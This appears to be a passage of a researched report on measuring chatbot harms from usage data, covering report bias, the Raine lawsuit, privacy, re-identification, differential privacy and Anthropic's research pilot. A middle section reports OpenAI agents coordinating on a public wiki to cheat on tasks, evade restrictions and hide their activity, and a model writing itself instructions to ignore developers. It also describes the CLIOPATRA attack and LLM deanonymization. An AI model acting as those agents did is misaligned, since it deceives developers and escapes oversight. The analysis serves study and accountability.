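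Flaw reports are the easiest of these to check, because other people can repeat the test. But a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a researcher sends a message like Colin's about the eleven number plates 200 times, and the chatbot confirms the delusion in 6 replies (3%). A developer who tried it 20 times would have a 54% chance of seeing no failures, so failing to reproduce the flaw would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The developer may also have changed the model in the meantime.

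### Why report counts mislead

Reports of harm per user can rank two products in the wrong order if one product's users report a larger share of harms. Suppose product A has 60 million users and causes 3,000 harms, while product B has 10 million users and causes 200. A causes 50 harms per million users and B causes 20, so A is two and a half times as bad. If A's users report one harm in ten and B's users report one in two, A gets 300 reports and B gets 100. That is 5 reports per million users for A and 10 for B, so B looks twice as bad.

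The count mixes two quantities:

reports per million users = harms per million users × share of harms reported

In this example, A is worse whenever B's users are more than twice as likely to report a harm. That could easily happen if B has a report button under every reply and A has only a hard-to-find form in its help pages. The same problem affects trends. If news coverage prompts A's users to report 30% of harms instead of 10%, A's reports will triple even though the product hasn't changed.

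Duplicates and errors add to the problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-written entries that link to news articles, and warns that the entries don't represent its official views. In early September 2026, the monitor had at least three entries about OpenAI agents taking over a German wiki in spring 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. The third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges it with a separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face and describes the largely dormant wiki as critical online infrastructure. Anyone who counted entries by the dates in their text would have recorded takeovers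 in 2023 and 2024, neither of which happened. The monitor is still useful for finding cases to read about.

### How drug-safety agencies use reports

Drug-safety agencies have the same problem, since doctors and patients report only some side effects. The agencies use these *spontaneous reports* to find *signals*, meaning suspicions worth testing, and then look for other data to test them.

The *proportional reporting ratio* is a common way to find a signal without knowing how many people take a drug. It compares the share of the drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the same share for all other drugs. For chatbots, suppose 40 of product A's 300 complaints mention delusions (13.3%), compared with 50 of the 1,000 complaints about all other chatbots (5%). The ratio is 13.3 / 5, or about 2.7. Agencies often look more closely at ratios of at least 2 when there are at least a few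 cases.

Unrelated complaints can distort the ratio. If A raised its prices and received 500 more complaints about billing, the share mentioning delusions would fall to 40 out of 800, or 5%. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would vanish, even though just as many users had delusions as before. This could matter for complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission, some of which are about subscriptions.

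The blood thinner dabigatran shows why agencies don't stop at reports. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the older drug it competed with. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it. The FDA then compared new users of the two drugs in health records, using a pilot of the Sentinel system, and bleeding didn't appear to be more common with dabigatran. That didn't settle the matter either, because a later FDA study of older patients found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the gut.

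The Center for Humane Technology explains that in Sentinel, health records stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them. Researchers send in a query and get back only the answer. Something similar could work for chatbots. If complaints raised a suspicion about delusions, each developer would run the same classifier on its own traffic. The test would be weaker than in medicine because chatbot logs seldom show outcomes such as a user no longer going to work, while hospital records do include harms such as bleeding.

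### Harms that users like

Ratings are probably the most plentiful kind of report, but for some harms they are higher where the risk is greater. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average, and this was true across subjects. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it.

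How users rate a harmful conversation seems to depend partly on whether they recognize the harm. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief still received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me".

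A thumbs-down can therefore reveal a harm that the user has noticed, but a thumbs-up is poor evidence that no harm occurred. In the formula for report counts, the share of harms reported may be close to zero while a delusion lasts, so zero reports would be compatible with any number of harms. User complaints have this gap, and so do OpenAI's automated searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. The first report about Colin is likely to come from his sister, or from Colin himself months later. To hear about such harms, a developer would need a form that relatives can use, and would need to ask users again later.

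Sharma and colleagues also worry that training on these ratings could reward disempowering replies. They tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and choosing the replies with the best scores made little difference to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This is mildly reassuring, because the preference model didn't favor disempowering replies as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably steer Claude away from them either.

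### The chat logs in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age sixteen, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, the public knows how he used ChatGPT only because his family searched for the records and the lawsuit made some of them public. The court filings allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did, discouraged him from talking to his family, and kept engaging with him as the warning signs became clearer.

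OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, it argued that the quoted excerpts needed more context and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both counts could be accurate. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. Chatbot replies are also usually much longer than a user's messages, so the chatbot could mention suicide six times as often even if every reply were appropriate. But a hundred referrals would not make up for a few replies that discouraged him from confiding in his family. To judge between the two accounts, a reader would need the full log in order, rather than excerpts chosen by either side, to see what the chatbot wrote just before and after each referral.

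If the excerpts are authentic, they establish that a released product gave those replies to a teenager in distress. That is reason enough for a developer to look for similar conversations. The excerpts don't show how common such replies are, and even the full log wouldn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Lawsuits can reveal more than most complaints because a court can order a company to hand over records it would not otherwise share. But they cover a very narrow selection of cases. Someone has to suspect the chatbot, get hold of the conversations and find a lawyer, and few people would do all that over a harm less serious than a death or a hospital stay.

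### The posts on a German wiki

Evidence of AI agents misbehaving can be public without anyone having complained. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of such misbehavior when they found DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents had been using it since May to leave each other messages about cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages. Seetharaman and Satter reported the findings for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September, the day the researchers published them.

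Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives a figure of roughly 18,000, perhaps because it counts posts rather than edits. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the messages appeared over six weeks under 3,700 different names. That would be about 430 posts a day on a site that hardly anyone used, so most of them plausibly came from machines. The messages also concentrated on technical questions of the kind AI companies use to train and test their models.

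Working out whose machines they were took several pieces of evidence, some much better than others:

- About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can type such a name, and the other half didn't mention OpenAI.
- Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies.
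- OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. They might have done so to investigate somebody else's agents.
- The posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. This is the hardest to explain if the agents belonged to another company.

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond properly to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. OpenAI then confirmed its role. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. OpenAI did not say in the statement when it had found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known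 for weeks and kept it quiet, and others described internal resistance to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

The confirmation is much stronger evidence about who ran the agents than anything on the wiki. The claim that OpenAI kept the episode quiet for weeks still rests largely on unnamed sources, although the visits to the site also suggest it. The European Commission also confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when.

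Some other claims about the case go further than the evidence. Several accounts refer to thousands of agents, but counting names doesn't establish the number of agents, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. The posts also show only what the agents wrote about their work, which may differ from what they did. For example, some posts described possible ways to attack the wiki's software, and one outside security expert told Reuters that efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this. The researchers acknowledge gaps in what they know about the agents' exact actions, and OpenAI's logs would be the obvious source for filling them.

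Outsiders also can't tell from the posts how common this behaviour was, because only OpenAI knows roughly how many agents it ran on similar tasks. If each name did belong to one agent and OpenAI had run 100,000 agents, 3.7% of them would have posted on the wiki. If it had run 10 million, the share would be 0.037%.

### Looking for more traces

The first find made others easier. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers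 couldn't link most of the sites to any company.

This kind of search finds agents that behave like those already known, so it would probably miss a group that behaves differently. Publishing the names also made them easy to copy. A June post signed "OpenAIResearcher" is reasonable evidence of the same group of agents, but an October post with that name could be a joke. The date of a post therefore matters, and a site's own edit history is better evidence of it than a screenshot.

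Site operators can see more than volunteers because they have the server logs. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an AI consultant, describes a 5 October report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. An operator can measure the load from these requests directly, but needs other evidence to attribute it to a company.

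Much of what agents do leaves nothing for outsiders to find. On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its voluntary procedure for such disclosures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases. In two, models had uploaded files to public hosting services, where a stranger might conceivably have found them. In another, a model had written instructions into its own context summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Models had also used one of the company's internal software repositories as a message board, much as the agents had used DseWiki, but volunteers could not have searched that repository.

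## What does each form of data cost users in privacy?

How much privacy a person loses through usage data depends on who sees the data, what they could infer about the person, and whether the person agreed. The table shows what is typical for each form of data.

| Form | Who usually sees it | What they could learn about one person | Did the person agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The developer's staff and contractors; everyone, if someone publishes it | Almost anything the user typed, including about other people | Explicitly for donated chats, otherwise often through a default setting |
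| Flag aggregate | The public | Very little, unless the group is tiny | Seldom asked |
| Cluster summary | Outside researchers, often the public | An unusual detail that survives into the description | Seldom asked |
| Agent telemetry | An employer's administrators and security staff, software vendors | Identity, working habits and sometimes subjects | The employer usually decides |
| Survey-linked panel | The research team | Usage together with health, mood or relationships | Yes |
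| User report | A company or agency; the public, if the agency releases it | Whatever the reporter chose to tell | The reporter did, but perhaps not the person described |

Published flag counts reduce users' privacy the least, since a figure like "7 of 10,000 active users" doesn't help anyone identify a user such as Colin. But checking such a count means reading conversations, and the 190 cases that the two clinicians confirmed in the invented example probably came from some of the product's most vulnerable users.

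User reports can expose someone who did not consent to them. Colin's sister could describe his delusion to a regulator without asking him, and his colleagues might recognise him even after the regulator removed his name.

### People who read ChatGPT conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI has been hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, so the reading has a safety benefit. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

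The contractors may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says this summary sometimes shows what the person used the chatbot for before and where they may live. OpenAI's page about its Privacy Filter, the model that removes personal details, says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. The filter could delete Colin's name and still leave an insurance office, a silver car and a manager he accuses of having him followed. A contractor in another country probably wouldn't recognise him, but one who knew somebody at that office might.

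Whether users agreed to this is in dispute. Users can opt out of letting OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that opting out doesn't remove earlier eligible chats. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their conversations, the company didn't answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page. Two users then filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic also uses human reviewers to improve its models, but only for users who opt in, and says it removes account identifiers first.

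Companies in Europe may still have legal duties to users even if they remove usernames from the data. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must tell people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify them.

Users seem to care about the privacy of their chatbot conversations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Each respondent also judged 30 hypothetical cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. They found the sharing more appropriate if they had consented, the data were anonymous, or personal details had been removed.

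It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may have objected to sharing in general. A safety researcher therefore shouldn't assume that a good purpose makes up for not asking permission.

### Why removing names is not enough

*Re-identification* means working out which real person a supposedly anonymous record is about, usually by combining facts that each fit many people. Suppose Colin's transcripts mention that he works in insurance, is 41, moved to his city last year and plays in a brass band. If the city has a million adults and 1 in 100 works in insurance, 10,000 people fit the first fact. If 1 in 50 of those is 41, 200 remain, and if 1 in 20 of those moved there last year, 10 remain. Few people play in brass bands, so Colin is probably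 the only one of the 10 who does.

Finding the person behind a pseudonym used to take hours of searching, which protected most people in practice. Language models have made the search much easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used them to match pseudonymous online profiles belonging to the same person. In the best case, the models found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

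Similar methods work on records of AI use. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents redacted records of people's exchanges with AI systems, and the agents traced some records to specific people by checking small clues against public sources. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tried this on 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about working with AI, which Anthropic had published. A first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 interviews, or 9.9%. A candidate is not a confirmed identity, and the same transcript could lead to different candidates on different runs. But Lermen and colleagues and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) both re-identified participants in this dataset.

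A long history makes the search easier. In one conversation about the silver car, Colin might mention only his job, but over five weeks of conversations he would probably mention the other three facts too. The persistent identifier that lets researchers follow Colin over time also lets an intruder collect his details in one place.

A linked questionnaire adds facts that Colin may never have typed, such as his age group and region. A colleague who knows these facts and knows that Colin took part may be able to find his entry. The colleague would then learn, for instance, that by 3 April Colin no longer felt he had people he could talk to.

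Consent makes such a study fairer but doesn't make Colin harder to identify. When he joins on 6 March, he can't know what he will type by the end of the month. His manager and his sister also appear in his conversations, and nobody has asked for their consent. If the researchers publish the data, he can't withdraw the copies other people have made, and a future model may identify him from clues that today's models miss. Researchers can lower the risk by keeping less data, as Phang and colleagues did when they stored only labels.

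### What a log without text can reveal

A log of which model handled each request can reveal something about what users asked, even if it contains no text. Many organisations send requests through a *router*, a program that chooses between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one based on the request.

Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured this with 1.7 million real requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. One router, RouteLLM, sent harassment and self-harm requests to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. The gap was 31 points for medical requests.

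A single routing decision reveals little about a user, but several together reveal more. Given 20 decisions from each of two users, one who often asked medical questions and one who never did, an observer could tell which was which about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With a different router, which sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%, though Chen considers that an upper estimate. The 71% figure is also exploratory, because the labels for medical requests were less accurate than Chen had required in advance.

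An employer who used such a log to find individuals would mostly find the wrong people. Suppose 60 of 1,000 employees at Nadia's company often ask medical questions and the rest never do. At this level of accuracy, a cut-off that wrongly flags a fifth of the other 940 would catch roughly half of the 60. The resulting list would have about 217 names, 29 of them correct. Acting on it would still be harmful.

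The people who can see such logs are often close to the user. At least six of the eleven systems Chen surveyed can record who used which model while text logging is off, and several do so by default. In organisations that use OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests. Another product, LiteLLM, never deletes its spending logs by default, so they can outlast the text by years. Because her employer has turned text logging off, Nadia might reasonably believe her questions are private.

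### Anthropic's standard for published summaries

A reader of a cluster summary shouldn't be able to identify any one person in it. In August 2026, Anthropic published the *threat model* it uses to test this, which describes who might attack the data, what they would want and what they could do. The threat model covers the summaries Anthropic shares with outside researchers, but not the company's internal use of the system.

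The standard has three conditions, which come from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board:

- **No isolation:** the data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. A summary about a 41-year-old insurance worker in a brass band would fail.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, such as Colin's social media posts.
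- **No inference:** the data don't support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual, such as that Colin is delusional.

The imagined attacker is based on the UK data protection regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic also assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models and knows how the system works.

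An attack can succeed without narrowing the data to one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to twenty real people much worse if they wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they liked swimming. It also counts an attack as successful if it reveals something sensitive about a small group, such as a local congregation, or about an organisation's unannounced plans.

A reader can sometimes recover a suppressed count by subtraction, as with the 25 "yes" answers in the earlier example. In Anthropic's example, a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it leads to one of the disclosures above. That seems reasonable for frustration, because the reader still doesn't know whose conversation it was. The same inference would be more worrying if the cluster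 concerned a single small workplace and the suppressed answer were "considering suicide".

Anthropic gave the threat model and the summaries from its three partner studies to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks to identify users or break the standard another way, with $1,000 of Claude credits and the offer of more. They didn't re-identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because a description can retain wording unique to a tool. Many unrelated people use the project, so the link exposed none of them. Anthropic still plans to change how the system writes descriptions and to run the same test on future releases.

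This is good evidence that the summaries contain no easy clues, but weaker evidence about the long term, because the summaries will stay public and later intruders will have more time and better models.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

The Imperial team worked with existing summaries, so they couldn't test an attacker who had interfered with the conversations beforehand. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attacker on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They added artificial medical conversations to real ones from WildChat and used the artificial ones as targets. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the user in a target conversation, and wanted to learn that user's disease. The attacker therefore planted conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the cluster's summary reveal private details.

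The attack correctly identified the disease of up to 65% of the targets and was almost always right when it gave an answer. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. But the 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. With Anthropic's Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attack gave an answer for 17% of targets, and every answer was correct.

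Those tests used only about 1,000 other conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy ran on Claude models, the share of targets exposed fell as the number of conversations grew:

| Conversations analysed | Targets whose disease the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Across all the models tested, Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible rating. The reasons it gave were often that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were too general to matter.

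Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical. The company reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

Sampling alone is a large obstacle for an attacker. If a company samples 250,000 of 500 million conversations, as in the earlier example, an attacker would have to plant about 100,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. Each of the target's conversations would still have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled.

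Annamalai and colleagues reply that the partner programme gives outsiders a motive and an opportunity to plant conversations. They argue that neither Anthropic's report nor the audit considered that a researcher who knows a study's design, or an acquaintance of that researcher, could tailor conversations to it. They also cite a threat report by Anthropic to argue that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than today's most likely one.

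This attack probably posed only a tiny risk to an ordinary Claude user in the 2026 studies. But most of the protection came from sampling and secrecy, since the experiment gives little reason to trust either the automated check or the instructions to leave out private details. A company that summarised every conversation on a small product would lose the protection of sampling.

### Hiding one person with random noise

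*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. The company adds random noise so that, for every possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without the record)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller one gives stronger protection. Some versions also allow a very small extra probability, called δ (delta), that the limit fails.

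Suppose a classifier flags 1,140 of 1.5 million users, and each user counts once. With ε = 1, the noise usually changes the count by at most one or two. The company might publish 1,139 or 1,142, and the rate would still be 0.076%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin was flagged. Even if they know whether every other user was flagged, the published count can raise this to at most 73%.

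Noise also prevents anyone from recovering a count by subtraction. If the company adds noise separately to the counts 70, 29 and 1, the last might come out as 0 or 3, and subtracting the other two noisy counts from 100 won't reveal its true value.

The same noise would make a true count of three almost useless, so it does the most damage to counts of rare harms. Privacy loss also adds up when a company publishes repeatedly. If Colin is in the count every week for a year, 52 releases at ε = 1 give a total ε of 52. Keeping the total at 1 would require noise of about 50 users a week, or 4% of the count. The guarantee covers only what the company publishes, so it doesn't protect users from contractors who read the transcripts.

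Free text is much harder to protect, because you can't add one or two to a sentence as you can to a count. A description either mentions the brass band or it doesn't. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a system built at Google. *SHIP* (2026), a paper on a newer system, describes the Google system as a differentially private version of Clio. Kairouz, one of the three CLIOPATRA researchers, also worked on the Google system.

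Urania first groups the conversations using noisy clustering. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts in each cluster. Finally, a model writes the description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. The brass band would be very unlikely to appear in the description unless "brass band" were on the list and many people in the cluster had mentioned one.

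This loses much of the detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The privacy budgets below exclude a small amount used to choose the keyword list.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
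| 16 | 8.9 million | 72% |
| 13 | 440,000 | 46% |
| 7 | 1,100 | 27% |
| 4 | 55 | 8% |

The number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest budgets. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. Small ones seem most likely, which would be a serious drawback in a search for new harms.

A language model acting as judge chose Urania's summaries over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of overall quality, because both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 for how well they described the original conversations. Each comparison also covered only one conversation, so the results don't reflect whole topics that Urania missed.

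In theory, a budget of 16 guarantees almost no privacy, but the noise can still make a real attack less accurate. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with a budget of 25, only 15% to 51% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. With a budget of 50, up to 100% were correct, depending on the model.

Larger samples allow stronger privacy guarantees, because the noise doesn't have to grow with the data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It reported results for about 800 clusters with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04. The noise ruled out precise comparisons on some measures, such as prompt length. The clusters covered popular uses like logos and floor plans, and the researchers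 removed any with fewer than 50 conversations, so the study doesn't show that Urania could find a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations.

Both Urania studies protect each conversation separately, but a user may have many. At a budget of 0.04, one of Colin's conversations could make a result at most 1.04 times as likely. If the data included all forty of his conversations, their budgets would total 1.6, and together they could make a result at most about five times as likely, which is still meaningful protection. The strictest budget in Urania's earlier tests was 4 per conversation, which would total 160 for Colin and give him no protection.

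## What does each form require of the developer?

Keeping conversations on a developer's servers protects users, but it makes outsiders depend on the developer for most of what they can learn. The table ranks the forms by how much the developer has to do, starting with the least. It includes experiments because they need the developer's help too.

| What the developer must do | What outsiders get | What the developer controls |
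|---|---|---|
| Nothing | User reports, donated chats | How easily users can report a problem or export their history |
| Let customers record their agents' actions | Agent telemetry | Which fields the log includes by default |
| Publish a number | Flag aggregates | The definition, the classifier, the period and whether to publish |
| Run a researcher's query | Cluster summaries | The sample, the products it covers and what to redact |
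| Join usage records to questionnaires | Survey-linked panels | Who gets an invitation and which labels describe their chats |
| Run an experiment | A comparison of random groups | Which versions people get, for how long, and which outcomes it records |
| Hand over text | Raw transcripts | Which conversations it kept, what it removes and who may read the rest |

Colin's sister can write to a regulator whether or not the developer agrees. Colin could request his chat history and donate it to a study, but the study would miss people who don't want strangers reading their chats. His employer could collect logs of what its staff's agents do, but only the developer can compare thousands of employers.

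Publishing a number takes little work, and the developer decides when to do it. OpenAI released three weekly mental-health rates in October 2025 and no new ones in its next two updates, so readers can't tell whether the rates rose, fell or went unmeasured. Suppose a company tracks ten harms whose true rates never change. Each quarter, about five of the measured rates will fall by chance. If the company publishes only those five, every figure that readers see will look like an improvement. The company could prevent this by announcing a fixed list of measures and publication dates in advance.

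Surveys and experiments are usually joint studies with company authors, such as OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab. Outside researchers can help choose the questions, and they get evidence that published counts don't contain. But the company's employees also help decide how to describe the results, and readers can't see which proposed studies the company turned down.

Handing over transcripts is technically easier than running an experiment, but it comes last because it reduces users' privacy and requires the developer to give up the most control. Anyone who holds the transcripts can apply a new definition of harm, including one that makes the developer look worse.

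### The terms of Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the best-documented case of a developer running outsiders' queries. Anthropic believes it was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

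The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form that Insights could run. The groups tried the questions on WildChat and could revise them one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic then ran and paid for each study, using about 250,000 conversations from April and May. None of the three samples included business or API customers.

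Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before sending the results. They changed or withheld a small share:

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question, for which Anthropic withheld all results because of the question's wording. Anthropic reports that in clusters describing misuse, it redacted only the details of how users had got around its safeguards and left in what they had attempted. It gave the groups a brief reason for each change. Its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, made the final decision on what to share.

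The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Their agreements limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break Anthropic's rules, its confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its method. It also published the exact outputs the groups had received, so anyone can check the groups' conclusions against the same clusters.

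Anthropic judged that the pilot was slow by an AI company's standards and took a lot of staff time and other resources. On 2 December, ten months after the partnerships began, two of the three write-ups were still unfinished. The company has invited other researchers to register their interest, but it hasn't decided whether it can support more studies.

### How independent were the three groups?

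Anthropic says that it secured both privacy and independence. The agreements support the claim of independence in publication, because they leave the groups free to publish findings inconvenient to the company. A less cooperative developer could interpret a right to review "confidential information" or "research accuracy" broadly, but the only corrections Anthropic reports requesting concerned its method.

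The pilot was also a fairly easy test of the promise of independence, because none of the studies set out to count a serious harm. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. Stanford found that in over half of conversations people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The promise would be harder to keep if a group found that Claude confirmed delusions in 1% of conversations.

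The Center for Humane Technology has a more basic objection to such partnerships, though it doesn't name this pilot. Researchers need contacts inside the company even to ask for access, and the arrangements are one-off and temporary. Because access depends on the company's goodwill, researchers may hesitate to publish unflattering findings.

The first part of this fits the pilot, since Anthropic acknowledges picking groups it knew. Groups it doesn't know can apply through the interest form, but Anthropic still chooses among them. The agreements protect only the current study and don't entitle a group to a second dataset, so a group that wants one has a reason to be tactful.

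When access to data depends on a company's goodwill, the body of research can be biased even if every paper is honest and nobody censors anything. Suppose ten groups each run one study, and five find something that embarrasses the company. The company invites back only the other five, who study the same harmless subjects and again find nothing embarrassing. Five of the 15 papers are then embarrassing, a third instead of half.

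A company can also end access for everyone. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access to its data in 2023 and how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study its platforms, in 2024. Studies that follow people over time are the most vulnerable to such decisions because they need long-term access.

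Anthropic's claim seems right about what the three groups could write, but the critics are right about who gets to study Claude and for how long. A better contract could reduce the developer's control over this, for example by guaranteeing several rounds of data whatever the first round shows, but removing that control would require someone other than the developer to choose the researchers.

### Does EU law give researchers a right to chat data?

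Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a regulator can require the largest platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The article applies to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. In September, the only other designated search engines were Google and Bing, so the law gives researchers no comparable right to conversations with Claude.

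Article 40 offers two routes. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on a service. This is useful for studying public posts but offers little on a chatbot, where most conversations are private. Paragraph 4 covers internal data, and the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) set out how it works:

1. A researcher at a research institution applies to a national regulator. The researcher has to be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, show that the data are necessary, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
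2. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides, normally within 80 working days.
3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researcher will get access.
4. The company can ask for changes, for instance because the data don't exist. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter security.

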